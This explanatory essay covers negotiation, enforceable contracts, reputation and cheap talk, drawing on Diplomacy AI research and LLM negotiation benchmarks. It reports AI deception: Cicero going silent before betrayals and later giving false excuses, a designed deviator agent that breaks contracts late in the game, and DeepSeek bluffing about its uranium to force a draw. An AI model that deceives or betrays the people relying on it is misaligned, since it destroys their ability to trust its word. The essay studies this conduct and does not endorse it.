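Negotiators call their best outside option their BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts a deal as worthwhile only if it is worth more to each party than that party's own BATNA. A party that values the deal and its BATNA equally may prefer to walk away, because a deal can bring risk, effort or damage to its reputation.

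In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models haggle over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no deal could benefit both sides, because the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest. Twelve models never made a deal in these cases, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one.

These results look excellent partly because the task was easy. The simulated party never went beyond its own limit, so a model could avoid bad deals by keeping to the limit in its instructions. Three simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage each round made no bad deals. GPT-4o-mini also made none, though it closed only 52% of the deals that would have benefited both sides. A model that refused every deal would have avoided the bad ones too. Zhang and colleagues set the value of walking away at zero in every case, so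 the models never had to work out what their alternatives were worth.

Models did worse in the five-party negotiation in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). Each party had a private score for every possible deal and a minimum score, its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those deals, at least one party voted for a deal that was worse than its BATNA. With reasoning on, that share fell to about 15%.

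Other models made the opposite mistake of rejecting good deals. Every game contained a deal that beat the BATNAs of all four honest parties, who could have passed it without the saboteur, but Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to reach a deal in 53% of games and Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning on, in 58.5%. Parties instructed to bargain hard rejected 72% of the proposals that beat their BATNAs in Gemini's games and 81% in Grok's. The rate of agreement therefore doesn't show on its own whether parties bargained well, because they may have accepted bad deals or held out too long.

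### Building an alternative before the talks

Sarker and colleagues assigned each BATNA in advance, but real negotiators often have to create theirs. A company may spend months finding a second supplier, and a government may need new customs posts before it can credibly threaten to leave a trade bloc without a deal. British ministers said in 2017 that no deal with the European Union would be better than a bad one. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted against leaving without a deal, which made the ministers' threat harder to believe.

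The division of 10 gives some idea of which alternatives are worth building. Suppose A spends 1 to create one. If this gives A an outside option of 3, its share stays at 5 and it has wasted the money. If the option is worth 7, A ends up with 6 after paying for it. If A instead spends the 1 on something that pays it 3 during a deadlock, it ends up with 5.5. Even when the investment succeeds, A and B have only 9 between them, because A spent the 1 on getting a larger share rather than on creating something they can both use.

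Diplomacy partly tests how well a player prepares alternatives to a deal. Austria can stay on good terms with Russia for years in case it falls out with Turkey, though this may mean giving up some gains. But it can only choose among the same six players, all of whom are competing for the same prize. A test of finding new partners could let each model spend part of a budget looking for them before the main talks begin. Some searches should find nothing useful, and in some games the best result should be to leave without a deal.

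## What changes when agreements can be enforced?

In April 2022 Elon Musk signed a contract to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and in July he tried to back out. Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, and he did so in October without a trial. A betrayed Diplomacy player can retaliate or warn the others, but can't ask a court to enforce the agreement.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

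In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two players who both keep a deal score 3 each, and a player who breaks it while the other keeps it scores 5. Suppose a court takes 2 points from anyone who breaks a deal. Breaking it while the other player keeps it then scores 5 − 2 = 3, the same as keeping it. With any larger penalty, keeping the deal scores higher.

A player does better by keeping the agreement even if the other player cheats, because keeping it scores 0, while cheating too scores 1 minus the penalty, which is negative. With a court, the players therefore no longer need to expect another round in order to keep the agreement. Austria would have no reason to stab Turkey on the last turn of 1908 if a court then took away more than Austria had gained.

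Enforcement also depends on how likely the court is to act. If the victim has only an even chance of proving its case, the penalty must be 4 rather than 2. Lawsuits are also expensive, so a small supplier may decide it can't afford to sue a large customer.

In contract cases, courts usually order compensation rather than a fixed fine. Turkey scores 0 instead of 3 when Austria cheats, so Austria would owe Turkey 3 and keep only 2. But if a new opportunity made breaking the deal worth 7, Austria could compensate Turkey and still have 4, and Turkey would be no worse off. Firms sometimes get out of contracts this way. Diplomacy players can compensate each other only with help on the board, and a promise of help next year is as hard to enforce as the promise they have just broken.

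### Parties and governments do their own punishing

Coalition parties often put their agreements in writing, but they normally can't ask a court to enforce them. In 2012 Conservative members of parliament blocked a reform of the House of Lords that their Liberal Democrat partners wanted. The Liberal Democrats said this broke the coalition agreement, and they responded by refusing to support new constituency boundaries that would have helped the Conservatives. The Conservatives replied that they had already held a referendum on the voting system in exchange for the new boundaries. Both parties could cite the written agreement, but it didn't settle what each owed the other.

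A party can also leave the government and help defeat it in a vote of confidence. This threat is powerful, but carrying it out can also hurt the party that leaves. Germany's three-party coalition collapsed in November 2024 after the chancellor dismissed his finance minister, who led the Free Democrats. The chancellor lost a confidence vote in December. In the election that followed, all three parties lost votes, and the Free Democrats lost all their seats.

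Governments get even less outside help enforcing their agreements. An international court can usually hear a case only if both governments have accepted its authority, and it has no police force. When the loser of a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization won't comply, the organization may let the winner retaliate by raising its own tariffs, but it doesn't punish the loser itself.

States rely mostly on reciprocity, monitoring and reputation to enforce agreements. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sharing some of its own data in response.

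A broken agreement in Diplomacy is much closer to a dispute between governments than to one between firms. In one respect players are better off than governments, because they all see every order at the end of each turn, so nobody can hide a broken promise of support. But they have to punish the betrayal with their own units, which they may need elsewhere.

### What binding contracts did in Diplomacy

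In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried adding enforcement to the game. They started with programs that had learned no-press Diplomacy by imitating people and then by trial and error. They gave these programs two ways to agree on contracts for the coming turn, neither of which used ordinary language.

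Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract was peace, and it took effect if both sides proposed it. If Austria and Turkey made peace, Austria couldn't move into a province that Turkish units occupied, enter a Turkish supply centre, or help anyone else do either.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each program could offer every other player a contract specifying all the orders both would give. Each program then chose one contract from those it had made or received, and a contract took effect only if both parties chose it. A program could therefore have only one partner a turn. If Austria offered Turkey a contract that mostly benefited Austria, Turkey would probably choose a better one from Russia.

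To find good contracts, the programs simulated the next turn under many possible agreements and used Nash's solution to compare them.

Kramár and colleagues first made every contract binding. They played programs that could negotiate, called Baseline Negotiators, against programs that couldn't communicate. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often with the detailed contracts and up to 1.56 times as often with the peace contracts. Their advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

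That advantage came at the expense of the players who couldn't make contracts. Outside the game, enforceable contracts can also increase the total benefit to be shared. A supplier may refuse to build a factory for a single customer unless a contract prevents the customer from backing out once it is finished, and if the factory isn't built, neither firm benefits.

### Programs that broke their contracts

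The researchers then let some programs break their agreements. A Simple Deviator made contracts but chose its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator worked out which orders would be best for it if its partner kept the contract. For example, Austria might plan an attack on Bulgaria because Turkey had promised to move its army out.

Both did better than the Baseline Negotiators, which went on trusting them however often they cheated. Kramár and colleagues therefore built two kinds of program that reacted. A Binary Negotiator refused to make any more contracts with a player that had broken one. A Sanctioning Agent went further and tried to reduce the cheat's chance of winning. It ranked its possible orders by

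V_i − α · V_j

where V_i is its own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the cheat's, and α sets how much it cares about punishment. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one set of orders would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the cheat 25%, while another would give them 18% and 15%. A Baseline Negotiator would choose the first, because 20% is more than 18%. The Sanctioning Agent would choose the second, because 18 − 15 is more than 20 − 25. It gives up two percentage points of its own chances to take ten from the cheat.

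| Programs | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators, with binding contracts | Programs that couldn't communicate | Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often |
| Simple Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Deviators won significantly more often |
| Conditional Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Deviators won two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | Deviators had a much smaller advantage, or none |
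| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | Deviators won much less often when most players were Sanctioning Agents |
| One Learned Deviator | Six Sanctioning Agents | Deviator won 1.0% to 1.7% more often |

The researchers designed the Learned Deviator, in the last row, to try to gain from cheating despite the punishment. It kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from cheating was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. The researchers tried many values for these two thresholds and kept the pair with which it won most often.

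The best version kept more than 99.7% of its contracts. With the peace contracts, it first cheated on turn 82 on average, in games averaging 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it cheated. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. A player can therefore keep most of its promises and still decide who wins with a betrayal.

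Agents that punish cheating also have to gain more from it than they lose. A Sanctioning Agent that stopped punishing would keep its two percentage points, and could still benefit if the others deterred cheating. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that such incentives can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that programs might need to play each other in several games or carry a reputation from one game to the next.

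These programs also had an easier task than human allies. Each contract covered a single turn and stated exactly which orders it allowed, so a program could always detect whether its partner had broken it. Human players often make vaguer promises that run for years, and they can disagree about whether someone has kept them.

### How often do real allies keep their promises?

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute, compares several estimates of how often states honour military alliances when war comes. Two studies from around 1980, one by Sabrosky and one by Siverson and King, put the figure at about a quarter. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors put it at about three-quarters.

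*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a fulfillment rate of 50%. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war.

| Study | Period | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
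| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds and co-authors | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% (41% for defence pacts) |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

Much of the difference between the early studies and the later ones comes from what they count as a broken promise. The early studies asked whether a state joined its ally's war. But many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some require a state only to consult its ally or stay neutral. Leeds and her co-authors checked what each treaty required. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, for example, the United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The American obligation under that treaty covered only communist aggression, so staying out of the war didn't violate it. (Storm notes that the United States also had a separate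 agreement with Pakistan.)

The gap between 74.5% and 50% has more to do with the years each study covered. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used a similar method but included the decades after 1945, and they found that reliability was much lower in that period. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also found a decline after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members. They trace it to a small number of closely related cases, so it may not show that governments in general became less trustworthy.

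The measured rate at which allies keep their promises also depends on whether researchers count whole alliances or individual allies, and Chiba, Johnson and Leeds produce estimates for both. If four out of five allies join a war, 80% of the allies have kept their promise, but a researcher might still count the alliance as violated.

Storm also objects that these studies usually count a promise to defend an ally as kept only if the state goes to war. In 1958 China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan. The United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and provided missiles, but it didn't join the fighting. Storm uses this crisis to question data which imply that the United States has fulfilled no alliance commitments since 1945.

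The data also leave out alliances so credible that nobody attacked them. Suppose there are 100 alliances, and members would honour 80 of them. Attackers can roughly tell which ones, so they attack only 4 of the 80 but 10 of the other 20. Researchers would then see 14 wars and 4 promises kept, a rate of 29%, even though members would honour 80% of all the alliances.

For the same reason, comparing these rates with the Learned Deviator's 99.7% doesn't show that programs are more reliable than governments. The program got credit for every quiet turn on which it kept a contract, while researchers count an alliance only when war breaks out and keeping the promise may require great sacrifice.

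*Previous commitments & future promises* cites research by Douglas Gibler, who found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. But the risk of losing future allies doesn't always stop states from breaking their promises. Nieman and Gibler argue that the strategic environment explains the reliability of alliances better than whether the allies are democracies. Similarly, in Diplomacy, Austria's past promises to Turkey matter less once an Austrian army is next to an undefended Turkish centre.

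### A binding peace that nobody wanted

Enforcement can make a deal safe to accept without making it attractive. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 language models played 54 two-player matches in which each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. The players can't see most of the map or each other's stocks of uranium. They can send non-binding messages and make agreements that the software enforces.

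| Offer | What happens if the other side accepts | Offers made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | The match ends in a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ceasefire | Neither side can make ordinary attacks for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum | The side that accepts surrenders | 59 | 3 |

The scoring gave the models good reason to refuse peace. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing. A player with an even chance of winning can expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so it should turn down the certain 1 point from a peaceful draw. A player should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one in three.

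If one player is going to win, the two can't both have less than a one-third chance of winning. The rules also allow both to lose by launching bombs on the same turn, but this never happened. So when the players agree about the odds, at least one of them should refuse peace. In Fearon's model, war destroys part of what the two sides are dividing. Here peace does, because the players have 3 points between them if they fight and only 2 if they settle. If a draw were worth 2 points to each, both would prefer peace whenever each had between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning.

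The ceasefires had a different problem. They didn't cover nuclear bombs, which decided 46 of the 54 matches. Either side could still launch one during a ceasefire, though doing so took more uranium. A player that agreed to a ceasefire could no longer use tanks to destroy its opponent's missile silo, but got no protection from a nuclear attack.

An ultimatum was worth accepting only for a player that was almost certain to lose, with less than a one-in-six chance of winning, because surrendering earned half a point and losing earned nothing. All three accepted ultimatums therefore gave the other side a full win.

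The only peace came from a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had a working silo and 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb. By Ricci's account it had 24, but GLM couldn't check. GLM had only 11, judged that it couldn't reach the silo in time, and took the draw. DeepSeek may have settled for too little, since it was only one unit away from a launch.

Ricci's set has only 3 to 15 matches per model, and he changed some of the rules along the way. The instructions also presented peace only as a way to force a draw. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether these models would accept an enforceable peace that was worth having.

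### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero played in a league where the only penalty for lying was the loss of other players' trust. Even so, Bakhtin and colleagues claimed to have made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests mainly on Cicero matching its messages to its planned moves. The team taught it to do this using examples from human games in which a lie-detecting program judged the speaker truthful.

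Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player and one of the paper's co-authors, told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even when it told players that it was about to attack them. Goff does the same in his own games, because a player who hears the truth about an attack is more likely to believe him when he says he won't attack. He said that Cicero learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but usually answered specific questions honestly.

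But because Cicero kept recomputing its plan, it could break a promise that was honest when made. If it promised Turkey support and then changed its plan after a better offer from Russia, nothing in its design required it to tell Turkey.

One of Cicero's filters could even prevent a correction, because it blocked messages that would reduce the value of Cicero's planned move, as a warning to Turkey would. Another filter was meant to catch messages that contradicted the plan, but in a test on about 1,000 messages it caught only 65% of those it should have. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans.

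Markus Zijlstra, another expert player and co-author, gave a less flattering account in August 2026. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes him. Zijlstra agrees that Cicero generally didn't lie about its moves. But when it had decided to stab a player, it often stopped writing to them. It would draft messages that were honest about the attack, and the filter would reject them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position.

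If Cicero was still working with the player afterwards, it often opened the next round of talks by apologising and saying it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often say the same after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

Cicero's statement was also untrue, since Cicero recomputed its plan whenever a message arrived. The honesty controls were designed around planned moves and didn't reliably catch false statements about the past. Cicero could make such statements without planning to deceive anyone, simply by repeating what people say in that situation, but the effect on the other player was the same as if it had lied on purpose.

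Goff and Zijlstra's accounts are compatible, because Cicero could "usually" give an answer and still sometimes withhold it. Neither says how often it stayed silent or made excuses, and both helped build it. Zijlstra was also speaking about games played four years earlier. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent a story that weakens his own team's claim. "Largely honest" seems a fair description of what Cicero said about its moves at the moment it said it, but too generous for how it treated its allies.

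The excuse also shows how a player can escape punishment when nobody can tell why they broke a promise. It made a deliberate choice look like what Putnam calls involuntary defection. Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents would have ignored the excuse, because they compared only a player's orders with the contract. This makes them hard to fool, but they would also punish an honest mistake as severely as a betrayal.

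## What does anonymous play remove?

At a club or tournament, Diplomacy players can see who they are dealing with. Someone who betrayed a neighbour last month may find that nobody trusts them this month, and others in the hobby recognise the best players' names. Meta's researchers invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had come first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play against their programs for *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020).

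An online organiser can hide all this. Cicero's league hid the players' usernames and the fact that one of the seven was a program. The website carried a general notice about AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues told players about Cicero only after the experiment, when asking for consent to publish the players' conversations.

Hiding usernames stops players from recognising someone they have met before, and hiding that a player is an AI stops them from treating it differently from a person. Players still remember what happened earlier in the same game, so if Austria stabs Turkey in 1903, Turkey knows in 1904 that Austria did it.

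### When is a stab worth a bad name?

Suppose a stab gains a player 4 points now. If later opponents recognise the player, they cooperate less, which costs the player 1 point in each of the next ten games. If r is the chance of being recognised, the stab is worth on average

4 − 10r

When names are hidden, the chance of recognition, r, is zero, and the player gains 4 points from the stab. If r is 50%, the expected loss is 5 points, so the stab leaves the player 1 point worse off on average. The stab breaks even when r is 40%.

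Anonymity also removes the reward for honesty. A player might give up 4 points to keep a promise and then gain 1 point in each of ten later games because people trust them. If nobody can recognise the player, the player loses the 4 points and gains nothing later. An anonymous league therefore can't show whether a program would build a good reputation and use it.

The result depends on how many later games the stab affects. In Cicero's 40 games, 82 people filled the 240 opposing seats, so the average opponent met it about three times. If only the victim remembered a stab, it would affect about two later games and take at most 2 points off the stabber's score. Even with usernames visible, the stab would still be a net gain unless the victim warned other people or the other players in that game remembered it too.

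Real negotiators can seldom hide who they are, and governments negotiating an alliance cannot do it at all. Some firms manage it for a while. In the 1960s Disney bought land in Florida through shell companies, and prices rose sharply after a newspaper identified the buyer.

### Why Meta didn't announce the program

Bakhtin and colleagues say they didn't tell players about Cicero because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and because they expected that players who knew would try to find it and then favour it or turn against it. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, though they often couldn't.

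Players in the league don't seem to have noticed that Cicero was an AI. No message during a game suggested that anyone suspected it, though one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards. But nobody had asked the players to look for an AI.

A program can do well even when players know that one is present. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a 200-game tournament in which each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew this, but not which player was the program. One version of Meta's program Diplodocus ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 27%, although its margin over the best humans was too small to be conclusive. However, the games allowed no conversation, so players could identify the program only from its moves.

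### Cicero against people who were looking for it

In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used to study lying, players could talk freely and knew beforehand that they would face a computer. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero averaged more centres than humans as each of the seven powers. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9), though these averages come from few human games, only five for England.

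Players also guessed which opponents were Cicero. The researchers graded the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of suspected programs that were programs with the share of programs that players found, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and even first-time opponents reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

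That conclusion may be too strong. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so a player who labelled all six opponents as programs would get an F-score of roughly 0.8, if the score measures success at finding Cicero. In the survey by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players agreed in only 12 of 42 responses that they could identify all the AIs. People who had played Cicero before identified it more accurately than newcomers did, which is better evidence of real recognition.

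Besides collecting the players' own labels for lies, the researchers measured broken commitments and persuasion. They had people enter their planned orders before the talks began, and counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in their plan. For Cicero, the researchers used the moves it had planned internally.

| Sender and recipient | Messages the sender marked as lies | Messages the recipient suspected | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
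|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5.3% | Not labelled | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | Not labelled | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | Not labelled | Not labelled | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to each other, relative to the number of messages they sent to each. The published figures, 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to humans, differ by a factor of about six because both are shares of all the messages humans sent, and humans sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other.

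Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California article, reports that people lied more once they had recognised Cicero. The table can't confirm this because it groups lies by recipient, not by whether the sender had already recognised Cicero. Cicero was also usually winning, and players may lie more to whoever is ahead.

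People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as each other's, although the researchers' software detected fewer broken commitments from it. The software was unreliable. When experts checked a sample, only 20 of the 39 cases it had flagged were real, and it had missed eight others. It was also limited to promises about particular moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that Cicero's messages during a game are "garbage" and don't reflect what it is doing. This is hard to reconcile with his team's finding that Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, though a vague message may contain no commitment to break. The results also come from a 2022 system with a small language model, and a current model would probably write more convincing messages and be harder to recognise.

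### Why disclosure can't take all the credit

Meta didn't measure persuasion, and its study differed from this one in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show that Cicero became less persuasive because players knew about it.

| | Meta, 2022 | Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What players knew | General notice on the website | A computer would be playing |
| Copies of Cicero per game | One | Three to five |
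| Human players | Members of an online league | Recruits from Diplomacy forums, paid at least $70 a game |
| Time to talk | 5 minutes a turn | 10 minutes a turn |
| Extra tasks | None | Entering plans before the talks, labelling messages, guessing who was Cicero |
| Usual end | After 1908 (16 turns) | After 14 turns |

The number of copies of the program in a game may matter most. If six people identify a single program, they can all attack it, but three people facing four programs are outnumbered even if they identify them all. The three people also have a reason to seek each other out, which could help explain why humans persuaded each other so often. Labelling every message for honesty may have made players more suspicious than usual.

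Humans' 21.1% success rate is therefore good evidence that people in these games persuaded each other more often than Cicero persuaded them, but it doesn't show why. Cicero may have made worse arguments, or players may have rejected good ones because they came from a program. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling players about Cicero in a random half of the games and keeping everything else the same. They could also falsely label some human players as AI.

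### How much did Cicero need to talk?

If Cicero won mainly through its moves, a bad reputation would hurt it less than it would hurt a player who relied on others' trust. To investigate whether it did, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Those three sent Cicero's normal messages in 60 games, only information about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

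Communicating about moves did best, but it added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres.

These games suggest that Cicero needed little conversation to do well against itself, but they don't show that it could have stayed silent among people. Copies of one program already plan in similar ways and may gain little from exchanging messages, whereas a person might attack a neighbour who ignores their messages or answers with nonsense. A gain of 0.9 centres would also matter, since the average player has fewer than five.

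### Do governments remember broken promises?

The stab model assumes that people who recognise a traitor will treat them worse. Political scientists disagree about how far this is true of governments. *Scorecard diplomacy and reputation* quotes Robert Keohane, who called reputation "a crucial resource" for a government that wants to make future agreements. He thought the most important part of a government's reputation was whether others believed it would keep its commitments.

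In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer argues that a nation's reputation isn't worth fighting for, partly because of how people explain behaviour. If a rival backs down, its opponents get what they wanted, and on his account they don't conclude that the rival is weak. They may think it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from the European crises of the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers judged what an opponent would do by whether it had backed down before. He and Mercer both think a state's power and interests explain behaviour in a crisis better than its record does.

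*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) challenges Mercer's theory by looking at how militant Islamists viewed American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world. It argues that observers' biases can prevent a state from earning a reputation for resolve even when it stands firm. This argument disputes Mercer's account of the psychology, but it also gives governments little reason to fight for their reputation.

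Much of this debate is about resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. A stab in Diplomacy instead concerns whether a player keeps promises to allies. A government could be feared for its resolve and still be known for breaking such promises.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances rather than crises partly because crises are a biased sample, since the strongest reputations may never be tested, just as attackers may avoid the most credible alliances. He found that leaders who had violated alliances were less likely to form new ones. *Previous commitments & future promises* accepts that reputation plays a role but objects that his models don't consider how power and democracy might change its effect. A very powerful ally, for example, may be worth having even if it has broken promises before.

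Gibler tracked leaders' reputations over their time in office. If a reputation belongs partly to the leader, a new president or prime minister gets something like the fresh start an anonymous player gets in each game, although the country's treaties, neighbours and army stay the same.

Other research also finds that reputation competes with other concerns. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* argues that governments consider a potential ally's record alongside their immediate needs. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* points out that states continue to form alliances with unreliable partners.

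One reason may be that some broken promises reveal little. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is a useful signal only if it helps separate reliable allies from unreliable ones. Suppose half of all governments are reliable, and that in an ordinary war reliable governments break their promises 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. After one broken promise, an observer should lower their estimate of the chance that a government is reliable from 50% to about 17%. But if the war was so dangerous that even reliable governments would have stayed out 45% of the time, and unreliable ones still 50%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

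*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, reports a growing consensus that reputation matters in some conditions, but criticises researchers for concentrating on resolve. The penalty for being recognised in the stab model is therefore uncertain. If later partners recognise the player but care only enough to lower the player's score by 0.3 points a game, the player loses 3 points over ten games, which is less than the stab gains.

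### What happens when everyone knows the negotiator is an AI?

A program with a good record could benefit if other players knew its name. Meta's researchers showed three experts games played by Diplodocus and other programs, without identifying the programs. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with. In an anonymous league, that kind of approval can't help a program form alliances in its next game.

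Copies of a program could also share one reputation. If a thousand copies negotiate for different customers and one of them breaks a promise, people may reasonably expect the others to do the same. Suppose a stab still gains 4 points but now loses 0.1 points in each of a thousand negotiations. The total loss is 100 points, so the developer has a much stronger reason than any single player to prevent stabs. But the developer can release a new version, and nobody can be sure that the old version's record applies to it.

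A known program may also face prejudice, as Meta feared. People may lie to it more or reject its proposals without considering them. And if it always reacts the same way, an opponent can learn to exploit it.

Moore and Fried tried to do this in games without conversation. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same program, and they played 35 games against each of three programs. An average score above an even share (14.3%) meant they were beating the program.

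| Program | How it chose orders | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Imitated human players | 39.1% |
| Meta's imitation model | Imitated human players more accurately | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | Used the imitation model, then searched for better orders | 5.7% |

The experts benefited from knowing exactly what they were playing against when they faced the two imitators, but not when they faced SearchBot, even though they played it last and had the most practice by then. An AI negotiator therefore doesn't need to hide its identity if it is hard enough to exploit. But SearchBot didn't exchange messages with the experts, and a program that negotiates in words gives its opponents more behaviour to study.

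A computer can also practise for much longer than a person. Meta's researchers trained one program to exploit the imitation model, and it scored at least 54% against six copies of it. Another scored at least 42% against a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot. A company that knows which AI model a supplier uses to negotiate could similarly buy access to that model and test thousands of opening offers before the real talks. It would still have to guess the supplier's private instructions and limits.

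## What do short private written talks leave out?

Players in Cicero's league had five minutes to negotiate before each set of orders. A player who divided that time evenly among the six others had 50 seconds to read, think and type with each of them. At that rate, even in a game that ran to the end of 1908, two players had only about 13 minutes for each other. Players couldn't see or hear each other, and their conversations were private and one-to-one.

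Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. It sent 5,277 messages over its 40 games, or about 132 per game, so it must have received about 160. In a full game of sixteen turns, Cicero and each other player would have exchanged roughly three messages a turn in total.

Blitz players exchange plenty of messages, but they have little time to check a plan against the map or ask a third player whether a story is true. Cicero's blitz games had about 1,000 messages each, if every player wrote and received as many as Cicero did. The slow games that Niculae and colleagues studied, where turns lasted nine days on average, had about 580 among all seven players.

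In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark for language models, the main limit is the number of rounds. The models exchange messages in three rounds each turn, all writing at the same time. Austria can make an offer in the first round, read Turkey's counteroffer after the second and accept it in the third. An offer made in the third round gets no reply before the models submit their orders. A model that takes longer than 30 seconds to respond gets another try, and if that fails too, it sends nothing. The researchers kept to three rounds to save money and make results vary less between games.

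### When words alone can inform

Diplomacy players can send messages freely and aren't bound by them, so economists would call these messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model of cheap talk in 1982. In theory, cheap talk may convey nothing, but it can be informative when the parties' interests are close enough (summarised in Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*).

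Suppose a government asks an ally for aid. Its need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and only the government knows which. The ally wants to send exactly what is needed, but the government wants 1 more than it needs. If the ally believed exact figures, the government would overstate its need by 1, so the ally can't trust them.

The ally can still learn something from a vaguer message. Suppose the government says only that its need is "small" (below 3) or "large" (above 3), and the ally sends the average for each case, 1.5 or 6.5. A government that needs 2 would like 3, which is closer to 1.5, so it has no reason to exaggerate. A government that needs 4 would like 5, which is closer to 6.5, so it says "large". If the government wants *b* more than it needs, rather than 1 more, the dividing line is 5 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 2.5, the government would say "large" whatever it needed,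 and the ally would learn nothing.

Some messages in Diplomacy are easy to believe because a lie would hurt the sender as well as the recipient. If Austria and Turkey are attacking Russia together and both send a single unit into Rumania, neither gets in. Turkey can therefore believe Austria when Austria says which province it will attack. "I won't attack Bulgaria" is much less informative, since Austria would want Turkey to believe it whether or not it was true.

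### One sentence between language models

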